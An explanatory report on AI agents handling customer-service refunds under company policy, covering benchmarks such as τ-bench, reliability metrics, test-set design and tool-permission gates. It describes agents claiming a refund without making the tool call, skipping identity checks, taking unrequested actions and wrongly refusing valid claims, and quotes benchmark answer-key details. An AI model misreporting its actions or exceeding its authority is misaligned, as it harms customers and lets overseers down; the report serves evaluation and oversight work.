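# AI agents in customer-service triage: delegating decisions under company policy, finding errors and keeping actions reviewable

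## What an AI agent does in support triage, and what policy allows it

Triage in customer service means deciding what a request is about, how urgent it is, and who or what should handle it. For a long time, human representatives did most of this work. Companies now give part of it to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that converse with customers and can also operate the company's software. The same system that reads a complaint may therefore issue the refund. A company that uses an agent this way has delegated decisions to it, and needs those decisions to follow its written policy and a way to find out when they don't.

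Estimates of how common this is depend on the measure used. In Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals by a company that sells AI agents, 66% of service organisations reported using them, up from 39% a year earlier. Respondents also said that AI works autonomously in 40% of the cases it helps resolve. In August the research firm Gartner (2026) found in a survey of 199 service leaders that AI spending had risen 38% while overall service budgets rose 2%. But in July Gartner (2026) had reported that customers' use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, and that only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. These findings are compatible because an organisation counts as an adopter however few cases its AI agent handles.

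### Chatbots, drafting assistants and AI agents

A rule-based chatbot responds to a button press or keyword with a reply that a designer wrote for that input. A drafting assistant uses a language model to read the case and propose an answer, but a human representative edits the answer, sends it and makes any change to the account. An AI agent chooses which record to open and what to ask next, and it can issue a refund itself.

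OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent only if it uses a language model to control the workflow. This excludes simple chatbots and tools that only classify a message's mood. Many companies run several kinds of AI tool at once. Typewise (2026), a vendor that surveyed 207 human representatives, described AI that drafts replies, routes tickets and, in some places, processes refunds or cancellations, often as separate tools.

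A bad decision by an AI agent can affect a customer's account directly, whereas a person has to approve a draft before it is sent. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) distinguishes agents from conventional chatbots by this capacity for side effects. In its design, the model only proposes an action, and the surrounding software decides whether to authorise it.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The system prompt is the standing text, often including company policy, that the model receives before the conversation starts. Retrieval means fetching further material, such as an order record or a policy article, for the model to read. A tool call is a structured request from the model for other software to run a particular function. A read action is a tool call that only looks something up, and a write action is one that changes something.

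*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built from simulated customer conversations, includes an AI agent that handles support for a small online shop. The agent has seven tools for making changes, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, and eight others for looking things up, doing arithmetic and transferring the customer to a person. The system prompt contains the whole shop policy. The agent never edits the database directly. To return an item, it must supply an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and ordinary code then makes the change.

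### One refund request, from arrival to closure

Take an invented case. A customer wants $80 back for headphones that arrived 34 days ago and have stopped working. The company's policy has these rules:

- A customer who has changed their mind has 30 days to return an item.
- A customer whose item turns out to be faulty has 12 months.
- The AI agent must check the customer's identity first.
- The AI agent may refund up to $100 at a time, and up to $200 per customer in 90 days.
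- Anything more needs a human representative.

At intake, the customer's message arrives by chat, email or phone, and the company's software opens a case. The identity check comes next. The shop policy in *τ-bench* requires the AI agent to find the customer's account by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already supplied an account number. If the check fails, the company can send the case to a human representative or ask the customer to try again.

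Then the AI agent classifies the request, for example as a fault or a change of mind. Routing uses this classification to send the request to a particular queue, team, AI agent or human representative. In an example from OpenAI, a first AI agent reads a question about a recent purchase and passes it to a second one, which has tools for tracking orders and starting refunds. Some companies leave everything after routing to people.

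If the AI agent keeps the headphones case, it retrieves the facts (the price, the delivery date, any refunds in the past 90 days) and decides by comparing them with the rule that applies. If the fault is real, day 34 is within the 12 months allowed and $80 is under the $100 limit, so the AI agent may pay as long as the customer has had no more than $120 in other refunds during the past 90 days. It then issues the refund, which is a write action, tells the customer, and closes the case. If the customer had already received $130 in refunds, the total would be $210, and the case would need a handover, meaning a transfer to a human representative.

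A person can step in at nearly any point in this process. Salesforce found that 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let customers ask for a person at any time, and in a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87% called that option essential. From January 1, 2027, California law will require businesses in the state with more than $500 million in revenue to connect a customer with a person or book a call back within 15 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

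The company can also bring in a person without waiting for the customer to ask. OpenAI recommends doing this when the AI agent still cannot work out what the customer wants after several attempts, and for high-risk actions such as large refunds. A human representative might take over the conversation, or approve the write action and let the AI agent continue. A reviewer can still reopen the case after it is closed.

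A classification error can lead to the wrong outcome even if the AI agent handles every later step correctly. Suppose a customer writes, "I'd like to return these headphones, they're no good any more," and the agent mislabels the request "change of mind". It then applies the 30-day rule for that label and politely refuses the return because 34 days have passed, even though the customer has a valid claim with about eleven months left to run.

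Neither refund limit would catch this mistake, because the limits apply to money paid out and a refusal pays nothing. A guard, which is a check outside the AI agent that can block a write action or send it back, wouldn't catch it either, because a refusal involves no write action. The company may never learn of the mistake unless the customer argues or somebody reads refused cases.

In some countries, the law also distinguishes between the two labels. Under the UK rules in *Accepting returns and giving refunds*, a seller must offer a full refund for a faulty item but owes one for a change of mind only in some cases. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, uses refunds as a worked example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It asks companies to have someone with suitable experience regularly review exchanges with customers, checking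 in particular that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any difference in time limits. A company is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm built the system.

### What makes a decision policy-bounded

A decision is policy-bounded when the company's written rules determine which outcomes are allowed and which steps are required. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes such a policy as a multi-page rulebook of things the AI agent must verify, offer and confirm before each action. The headphones policy is much shorter. The airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for *τ-bench* is closer to a real company's policy, though it is also simplified.

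**Eligibility conditions** determine which customers qualify for which actions. At this airline, any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers can always cancel, while everyone else needs travel insurance and a reason that the insurance covers. The booking software checks none of these conditions, so the AI agent has to apply them correctly before it makes the tool call. In the same test, the shop's exchange tool does return an error if the order has not been delivered. The written policy may not show which rules code enforces and which depend entirely on the model's reading.

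**Limits of authority** determine which permitted outcomes the AI agent may grant alone. A $150 refund for faulty headphones is valid under the invented policy, but the AI agent can't approve it itself. These limits are easy to confuse with eligibility, and an AI agent that treats "above my limit" as "not allowed" will reject a valid claim that it should have escalated.

**Required steps** often come in a fixed order. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a business customer whose service is down. The AI agent must verify what the customer's contract covers, create a ticket, and offer one 30-day extension. It may offer a 50% service credit, once, only if the customer declines the extension. These actions are all ordinary, and a sensible newcomer might well go straight to the credit. The company chose the order, so a model cannot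 work it out from common sense.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides an AI agent's compliance failures into forbidden actions, such as granting a change to a customer who doesn't qualify, and missed steps, such as skipping identification or confirmation. The headphones example shows that wrongful refusals should be added to the list.

**Exceptions** change the normal result. When the airline cancels a flight, the AI agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only if the customer has silver or gold status, holds travel insurance or flies business class. The customer must also complain and explicitly ask for compensation, so a qualifying family of four can get $400 only if they ask. The permitted outcome therefore depends on what the customer said as well as on what the records show.

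**Gaps** are cases for which the policy has no rule. The headphones policy doesn't say what proof of a fault the customer must give, or what to do about headphones that failed because someone dropped them in water. The *τ-bench* shop policy forbids the AI agent to make up procedures, and limits transfers to requests the agent cannot handle within the scope of its actions. These rules don't quite settle the headphones case, because the $80 refund is within scope and the tool for it works, but there is no rule about evidence. OpenAI advises anticipating common variations and writing a branch for each. Branches can't cover every case, so a company also needs a default for when no rule applies, and sending the case to a human representative is the obvious candidate.

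### Outcome, procedure and truth

Judging a finished case means asking separately whether the outcome was permitted, whether the AI agent followed the procedure, and whether it told the customer the truth. The headphones case shows how the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to another is no, assuming the fault is real and the person writing is the buyer.

| What the AI agent does | Outcome permitted? | Procedure followed? | Customer told the truth? |
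|---|---|---|---|
| Checks identity, refunds $80, confirms the refund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds $80 without checking identity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Checks identity, refunds $80, adds that faults have only 30 days' cover | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks identity, announces a refund, never makes the tool call | No | Incomplete | No |
| Checks identity, applies the change-of-mind rule, refuses | No | Only for the wrong kind of request | No |

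The second row is a near miss because the AI agent skipped a check that policy required, though the case ended correctly. Without that check, the agent would have paid a stranger just as readily. In the third row, the amount is correct, but the customer may not bother to claim when something else breaks in month five.

Checking only the final record misses both. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test, which scores the final database and some required information in the replies. An AI agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, break the policy, and still pass. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created *CXBench* to measure how much this kind of scoring misses. In their opening example, two AI agents file identical bank disputes for a customer, but only one gives a notice that US payment rules require in that situation, about confirming the error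 in writing and where to send the confirmation.

Across seven models and 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also met the process requirements. The grading is strict because a single failed finding, however minor, fails the whole run, so the failures include both trivial slips and serious ones. Failing these checks is not a legal finding against anyone.

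Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, treat truthfulness as a separate criterion. They divide an AI agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, then compare these to check whether the agent complied with policy, described the policy accurately, reported the data it retrieved correctly and had done what it claimed. They ran three models, all since superseded, on the *τ-bench* shop and airline tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes contained at least one violation, including cases where the agent ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. A language model did the judging, but the researchers also read all 131 suspect airline successes and agreed with it on about 94% of them.

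One failure recurred with GPT-5, the strongest of the three. After the customer confirmed a change, the AI agent promised to make it but didn't make the tool call. The customer would reasonably assume the change had been made, and might not look for the $80 until the next bank statement.

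## Testing how reliably an AI agent applies policy

A company can measure how often its AI agent makes mistakes like these by running it on cases whose correct outcomes are already known. The best-known public tests of this kind are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, published the first in 2024 and has since released two major extensions. A company can't use these tests to predict how its own agent will handle its own rules, but they show what such a test needs, and the faults researchers have found in them show what can go wrong.

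### How a τ-bench test works

Each task has an answer key and an instruction for a simulated customer, and the AI agent sees neither. In one shop task from Yao and colleagues, a second language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both figures. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The answer key lists one write action, the return of the water bottle with a refund to a particular credit card, and two amounts the AI agent must mention, $54.04 and $41.64.

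The two models then exchange messages. The AI agent has the policy and the tools, while the customer model has its instruction and the conversation but can't see the tool calls. When the customer model ends the conversation, software compares the final database with the one the correct write actions would have produced. It also searches the AI agent's messages for the required amounts. A run scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, so an otherwise correct refund to the wrong card scores 0.

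This scoring takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. But it only works if each task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues tried to ensure this by writing an instruction, running an AI agent on it, reading the result, removing any ambiguity they noticed and running the agent again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and re-examined the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

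τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench that Sierra released in June 2025, makes the test harder by letting the customer act too. The AI agent may have to guide a customer through fixing their phone service, and it fails if the customer never carries out the steps.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single policy text with 698 documents from an invented bank. The AI agent has to search these for the rules and for many of its tools, which only the documents mention. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an AI agent that handles the requests in the order they came can apply each policy correctly and still fail the task.

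Sierra's *τ-voice* turns 278 of the existing tasks into phone calls. The simulated caller has an accent, interrupts, and speaks over street noise on a compressed line. The policies, tools and scoring stay the same, so voice scores are directly comparable to text scores. An agent that mishears one letter of a name may be unable to verify the caller's identity and so fail the whole task.

### Measuring repeated success with pass^k

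A language model can handle the same request differently each time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the share of tasks that an AI agent solves in all of k independent attempts. The older measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where a developer can discard failed attempts, but not customer service, where each attempt can have real effects, such as issuing a refund.

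To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for each task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the fraction of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The overall score is the mean over tasks.

Suppose an AI agent solves the headphones case in 6 of 8 runs. For k = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimated chance that four runs all succeed is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.32. This shortcut overestimates the chance on average, because a lucky sample raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

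Two AI agents can each succeed in 90% of runs but have different pass^8 scores. If one fails at random in 10% of its runs on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. If the other always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 0.90.

If an AI agent's failures are random, one customer may get an $80 refund for headphones while another customer with identical headphones doesn't. The company can't single out a category of risky cases to withhold from the agent, so it needs checks that apply to every case. One option is to have the agent decide each case twice and send it to a human representative if the decisions differ.

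An AI agent that makes the same mistake every time might wrongly refuse every fault claim made after day 30. Running a case again won't reveal the problem, because the agent will give the same wrong answer. The refusals will continue until the company notices and either corrects the instructions or sends all such claims to people.

The pass^8 score adds information about whether an AI agent fails on the same cases each time. It is not the chance of serving eight customers in a row correctly, which is 0.43 for both AI agents if different cases arrive at random.

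### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

The table gives the leading score at each date. Pass^1 is simply the average success rate.

| Date | Test | Leading model | Pass^1 | Repeated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | about 61% | pass^8 about 25% |
| 2024 | τ-bench, airline | GPT-4o | about 35% | – |
| August 2025 | τ-Voice | gpt-realtime-1.0 | 30% | – |
| March 2026 | τ-Knowledge | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | pass^4 9.3% |
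| April 2026 | τ-Voice | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | 67% | – |
| May 2026 | τ-Knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | pass^4 20.6% |
| Late 2026 | τ-Knowledge | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The 2024 scores are out of date. By spring 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models routinely scored above 80% on the shop, airline and phone-support tasks. Scores in voice conversations were approaching those in text, where the best models scored about 85%.

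Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes the latest banking scores on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, where Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%) are just behind the leader. In March, the best score for a model given every necessary document in advance was 39.7%. The late-2026 leaders score higher even though they have to find the documents themselves.

Some of the rise may come from changes in the test set-up. Between March and May, Sierra began giving every model a choice of three search methods, and Artificial Analysis runs the test itself. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports a score of only 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 in July, at medium reasoning effort and with plain keyword search.

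But the models' behaviour changed too. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and that it searched again when a customer revealed something new. Weaker models often did everything the task required and then took an action nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud report as well as ordering a replacement card.

An AI agent can score 51% on the banking test and still get most of its actions right, because a task can require many actions. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the banking tasks require a median of eight write actions. If an AI agent got each of eight actions right 90% of the time, independently, it would complete only 43% of such tasks. A refund for headphones needs one write action, so a company with simple requests should expect a higher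 success rate than the banking test suggests.

### What the scores prove

An AI agent can fail a task because the answer key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes answer keys that named the wrong passenger or required cancellations that the policy forbids, and other tasks that were impossible because they referred to dates that had already passed.

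In other tasks, the answer key was defensible, but so were other answers. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found seven such tasks among the 50 airline tasks. Under one clause, the AI agent may offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Three models, each running the task four times, read this as requiring a change to the booking first, and withheld the compensation certificate. The answer key included the certificate even without a change, so all twelve runs failed.

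Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the two weaker models each gained less than one percentage point. Cao infers that ambiguity lowers scores more for some ways of reading a policy than for others. This is plausible, but seven tasks provide little evidence for comparing models.

Sierra has since repaired many tasks. It acknowledged that its March 2026 release, τ³-bench, included corrections from an Amazon audit and from Anthropic. The release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks by Cao's count, including all seven ambiguous ones, but it did not change the policy.

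The correct action in two of these tasks depends on whether a passenger with a basic ticket, which doesn't allow flight changes, may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. This is allowed under the repaired answer key for one task but not under the key for the other. One more sentence in the policy, stating whether an upgraded ticket can be changed, would have settled both.

The scoring software can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine tests of rule-based decisions, from tax calculations to office work. One tax scorer deleted decimal points, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Fixing this and a related fault raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, even though their answers had not changed.

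A different scorer checked only part of the answer. The task was to tell managers what some equipment would cost and whether their budget covered it, but the software looked only for the cost, so replies with the correct total got full marks even when they were wrong about the budget. Similarly, a refund test that only searches for "$80" would accept "we can't refund your $80".

Leaked answers also raise scores. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results from one AI agent because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The problem is subtler when an AI agent learns from its mistakes. After each failure by Claude Sonnet 5, Tablan and colleagues stored lessons from the correct actions in a memory for the model, then ran the same tasks again. Success averaged 39.7% over four rounds. This fairly measures learning from corrections,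 but it would mislead in the table above, where nobody had shown the models the solutions.

Simulated customers are easier for an AI agent to deal with than people are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information early. When the AI agent made a mistake, they adjusted without complaint, whereas people objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Even the human participants were paid volunteers acting out a script, with none of their own money at stake.

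Results also depend on which model simulates the customer, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found by testing the same AI agent with different simulators. Shi and colleagues found that their simulator made errors serious enough to spoil the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. This shows that the simulator follows its script, but not that it behaves like a real customer.

An AI agent can skip required steps and still leave the database correct, which also inflates pass^k. When Cao and colleagues stopped counting successes that broke procedure, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Before the correction, GPT-5 had scored 58% on the shop tasks and 44% on the airline tasks. Lim and colleagues address part of this problem by also reporting the share of tasks in which the agent changes something before verifying the customer's identity. A company could add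 the same measure to its own tests without much work.

Mistakes in answer keys mostly lower scores, while easy customers and unchecked steps raise them, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The scores are good evidence that models have improved and help in choosing candidates to try, but they don't reliably show how often an AI agent will break a particular company's refund policy.

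### Reliability beyond the success rate

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: does the system behave the same way each time, does it cope with disturbances, can it predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad are its failures? They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

Four measures concern consistency. Outcome consistency is the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the AI agent above that fails at random would score 0.64, and the one that always fails the same tasks would score 1. The other three measures compare the kinds of action taken, their order, and the resources used.

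The researchers also measured robustness by making tools fail, changing data formats and rewording instructions. For each of these three disturbances, they divided the success rate by the normal rate and capped the result at 1.

The three measures of predictability use the confidence rating that the AI agent gave after each task. Calibration measures whether the tasks it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The Brier score combines the two. The remaining two measures, which cover safety, are how often a run breaks no rule and how severe the violations are when they happen.

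The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on a test of general assistance. Reliability improved much less than accuracy, although it improved moderately on the customer-service tasks. The AI agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order, which matters when policy requires an identity check first. Many handled broken tools well but had trouble when an instruction was reworded. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

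The results on *τ-bench (airline, clean)* show why tests need to measure both success rate and outcome consistency. The top-ranked AI agent succeeded in 83.1% of runs and scored 0.77 for consistency. The second-ranked agent succeeded in 78.5% but scored 0.50. Another succeeded in 32.1% and scored 0.69, largely because it failed the same tasks every time. The test has 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points and small differences in this ranking mean little.

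The top-ranked AI agent's discrimination score was 0.68, so a company that handed over only the cases in which its AI agent had low confidence would miss many of the errors.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an AI agent is deployed beyond a pilot, and making those requirements stricter the more the agent does alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful to a human representative, who can catch its errors, and still be unfit to issue refunds unsupervised.

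### Building a test set from a company's own policy

The first step is to split the policy into separate requirements and number them. *PolicyGuard* found 43 in a 167-line airline policy. It then compared them by hand with a checklist that a language model had written from the same policy, and found that the checklist gave some passengers three free bags where the policy gave four. The headphones policy has about six requirements, so a person can do this by hand in minutes.

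The next step is to look for places where the policy text allows more than one answer. This is best done before writing any answer key, because the key's author tends to settle such questions without noticing. Cao checks whether each clause covers the situation, settles the edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on something unstated.

The headphones policy fails all four. It has no rule for water damage. It doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, or whether the AI agent may split a $150 refund into two $75 payments to stay under its limit. It also doesn't define what counts as a fault.

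The policy's owner should answer these questions by changing its text. If the owner wants to leave a question open, the answer key should accept every outcome that the text supports, and the company should report those cases separately.

The next step is to write the test cases. In the examples below, time limits run from delivery, the owner has forbidden split payments, and cases that no rule covers go to a human representative. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the identity check succeeds and there are no earlier refunds.

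| Type | Facts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Faulty, day 34, $80 | Check identity, refund $80 once |
| Refusal | Change of mind, day 34, $80 | No refund, and the customer hears the right reason |
| Refusal | Faulty, day 34, $80, identity check fails | No refund and no order details; try again or hand over |
| Boundary | Change of mind, day 30 | Refund |
| Boundary | Change of mind, day 31 | No refund |
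| Boundary | Faulty, $80, $120 in recent refunds | Refund |
| Boundary | Faulty, $80, $121 in recent refunds | Handover, with no refusal |
| Combined rules | Faulty, $150, customer suggests two payments | Handover |
| Policy gap | Dropped in water, day 34, $80 | Handover, with no promise of a refund |

Several of the test cases differ in only one fact. If the AI agent correctly handles a request made on day 30 but mishandles the same request made on day 31, the company knows which rule to check.

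Refusals need particular care because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and so does an AI agent that crashes or does nothing. The key for a refusal should therefore require the AI agent to look up the order and give the correct reason. For permitted actions, the key should also rule out extras, such as a second refund or a voucher that nobody requested. In every case, the key needs to include the required steps and their order, or a run without an identity check will pass.

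Someone who didn't write the answer key should check it. Shi and colleagues had two outside reviewers audit every banking task and work through at least one correct solution by hand. A smaller check can also find errors. In *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for transit ticket kiosks, an outside annotator reviewed 50 cases and found one where the answer key had a charge for two adults instead of one.

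The scoring software also needs to be tested, using conversations that contain deliberate errors. In one, the agent might issue a refund before checking the customer's identity; in another, it might announce a refund without making the tool call. If the software accepts these conversations, its scores for the real AI agent are unreliable. Xiao and Cai found the budget error by giving that scorer deliberately wrong replies.

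Real messages, with personal details removed, are better models for test customers than invented ones. Some customers should be vague, mention the fault only when asked, or argue. Others should make claims that the records contradict, such as that a manager has already approved the refund. A simulator can play the customer in most tests, but people should do it in a sample of them, so the company can see how much easier the simulator is for the AI agent to handle. In a few tests, the refund tool should time out, because an AI agent that simply tries again may issue the refund twice.

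A test should run every case several times and report pass^1 and pass^k for each type of case. A single average of 95% could hide that the AI agent refuses every fault claim after day 30.

If an agent issues no wrongful refunds in 100 independent test cases, its true rate of wrongful refunds could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a company with 10,000 similar requests a month, that would be about 300 wrongful refunds. Running one case 100 times doesn't count as 100 independent cases, because it only tests how the agent handles that case.

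The company should keep part of the test set hidden from anyone who writes the AI agent's instructions or examples, and rerun the whole set whenever the model, the policy or a tool changes. Errors from live service make good new test cases. But once someone has rewritten the instructions to fix an error, that case can only test whether the fix still works. Testing whether the AI agent has learned the rule requires a new case with different facts, such as a kettle that fails in month five.

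## Deciding which decisions the AI agent may take

Tests can measure how often an AI agent gets each type of case wrong, but they can't determine how many wrong decisions a company should accept. An error rate of 2% may be fine for issuing $10 vouchers but far too high for closing accounts. For each kind of decision, the company has to choose how much the AI agent may do alone, and then set up its software so that the agent can't do more.

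### Sorting decisions by outcome

The first step is to list individual decisions. A topic such as "refunds" is too broad for one entry, because paying a fault claim, refusing one and making an exception can go wrong in different ways. Granting a request and refusing it should therefore be separate entries. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) likewise treats reading records, drafting replies, classifying cases, sending messages, changing records and committing money as separate grants of authority.

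The company can then ask five questions about each entry:

- Cost of error: how much does a wrong decision cost, whether the company or the customer bears the loss?
- Reversibility: can the company undo the decision, and would anyone notice in time? Moving a ticket out of the wrong queue takes a minute, but money paid to a stranger rarely comes back.
- Clarity of the rule: would two trained human representatives reach the same answer from the policy? The company can find out by giving both of them the same 20 old cases.
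- Availability of the facts: do the company's records contain what the decision depends on? They show when the headphones arrived, but not whether they have stopped working.
- Effect on the customer's rights: could a mistake deny the customer something the law guarantees, such as a remedy for a faulty item?

The company should first check how clearly its policy settles the case. If no rule covers the case, a person should decide it. If a rule exists but applying it takes judgement, or a necessary fact is missing, the AI agent should at most recommend an answer. If a mistake would be permanent or would deny a legal right, a person should approve the decision beforehand. For everything else, the company can weigh the cost of checking decisions against the cost of errors.

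Sometimes the company can change its policy so that the AI agent doesn't have to verify a fact. For example, it could accept the customer's word about a fault for refunds up to $100, so the agent would only have to check dates and amounts. Some customers will lie, so the company would pay some refunds it doesn't owe in exchange for faster decisions.

### Counting wrongful refusals

Wrongly refusing an $80 refund is the same kind of error as wrongly granting one. Either way, the AI agent has misapplied the policy, and the company or the customer has lost $80. But the company's accounts show a wrongful grant as money spent and a wrongful refusal as money saved, so a manager who judges the AI agent by its refund spending will prefer one that refuses too many refunds.

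The estimated harm of a wrongful refusal has to include the customer's loss. If the company counted only the money it pays out on claims, refusing a valid claim would count as a gain, and checking refusals would never seem worthwhile. The company may also lose the customer's later purchases, pay for a second conversation with an angrier customer, or face a legal claim.

A wrong refusal and a wrong payment need not be equally large errors. A company can reverse a refusal more easily than it can recover a payment, but only if it learns of the mistake. It should therefore measure the error rate for refusals separately and read a sample of refused cases even when nobody has complained.

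### Four levels of authority

At the **suggest** level, the AI agent gathers the facts and recommends a decision, but a human representative makes the final decision and carries it out. At **act after approval**, the agent prepares the exact write action or refusal, and software holds it until a person approves. At **act with later review**, the agent carries out the decision immediately, and people check a sample of finished cases. At **never act**, the agent may collect details such as an order number, but it passes the case on without recommending anything or telling the customer what to expect.

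Holmström uses three tiers of authority for AI agents. In the lowest tier, the agent only advises. In the middle tier, it may take narrowly defined actions after specified checks pass, and in the highest, it may complete a whole class of routine cases. Both upper tiers let the agent act without a person approving each case, so a company that wants case-by-case approval needs a separate tier for it.

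For the headphones policy, the levels might look like this if the company accepts the customer's word about small faults:

| Decision | Main consideration | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 for a reported fault on day 34 | Clear rule, dates on record, modest loss | Act with later review |
| Refuse a return on day 34 after the customer confirms that nothing is wrong with the item | Clear rule, little chance of a mislabelled fault | Act with later review |
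| Refuse a return on day 34 when the message says the item is "no good any more" | May deny a valid fault claim | Act after approval |
| Refund $150 for a reported fault | Above the AI agent's limit | Act after approval |
| Decide whether a cracked headband is a fault or damage | Needs judgement | Suggest |
| Decide a claim for headphones dropped in water | No rule | Never act |

The two refusals have the same date, price and proposed outcome, but they belong at different levels because the AI agent is much more likely to be wrong about the second.

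### Enforcing the levels through tool permissions

A system prompt can't reliably keep the AI agent within its authority, because the model can misread an instruction or a customer can persuade it to ignore one. Tool permissions set a firmer limit. Jin and colleagues show how these work in *Agentao* with a support-ticket case in which the AI agent has four tools: one looks up the customer's profile, one searches the help articles, one drafts a reply, and one sends it.

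The agent can look things up and draft replies freely, because none of that affects the customer. When it tries to send a reply, the surrounding software can allow it, block it, or hold it until a person confirms.

In the example rule, the software allows sending only if the call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9. The model supplies this value itself, so a wrong answer will get through if the model is sure of it. Jin and colleagues note that the particular threshold isn't the point of the example, but a company still shouldn't copy the rule. A refund gate could instead rely on facts that the model's confidence can't change, by reading the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the order database and confirming that the identity check succeeded.

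Each level of authority corresponds to a setting. When the AI agent may only suggest actions, it gets just the tools for reading and drafting. When its actions need approval, it also gets the write tool, but the software holds every call. When its actions are reviewed later, the software allows calls within the limits and holds any that exceed them. For decisions the agent must never make, the company leaves out the tool and adds a rule denying it, in case somebody installs it later.

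In customer service, denying any write action that no rule mentions is safer than allowing it by default. *Agentao* applies fixed safety checks and restrictions first, then the company's own rules, then the rules of a general operating mode. If no rule matches a known tool, the software asks for confirmation if the tool is marked as needing it, and otherwise allows the call. If a company added a voucher tool but forgot both the mark and the rule, its AI agent could give out vouchers without confirmation.

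Requiring approval for messages can catch refusals that requiring approval for refunds would miss, but approving every message in a live chat would be too slow. The company could require a separate tool call to close a case as refused, and hold that call for approval when the customer's words suggest a fault. The AI agent might still announce a refusal in the chat before making the call, so the software should also flag conversations that end without a recorded outcome.

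Jin and colleagues explain how to build the gate, but they did no quantitative testing, so their case provides no evidence of how many bad replies it would stop.

### When prior approval pays for itself

Let p be the probability that the AI agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without approval, the expected cost per case is pL. With approval, the company pays c for every case and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost per case is c + p(1 − d)L.

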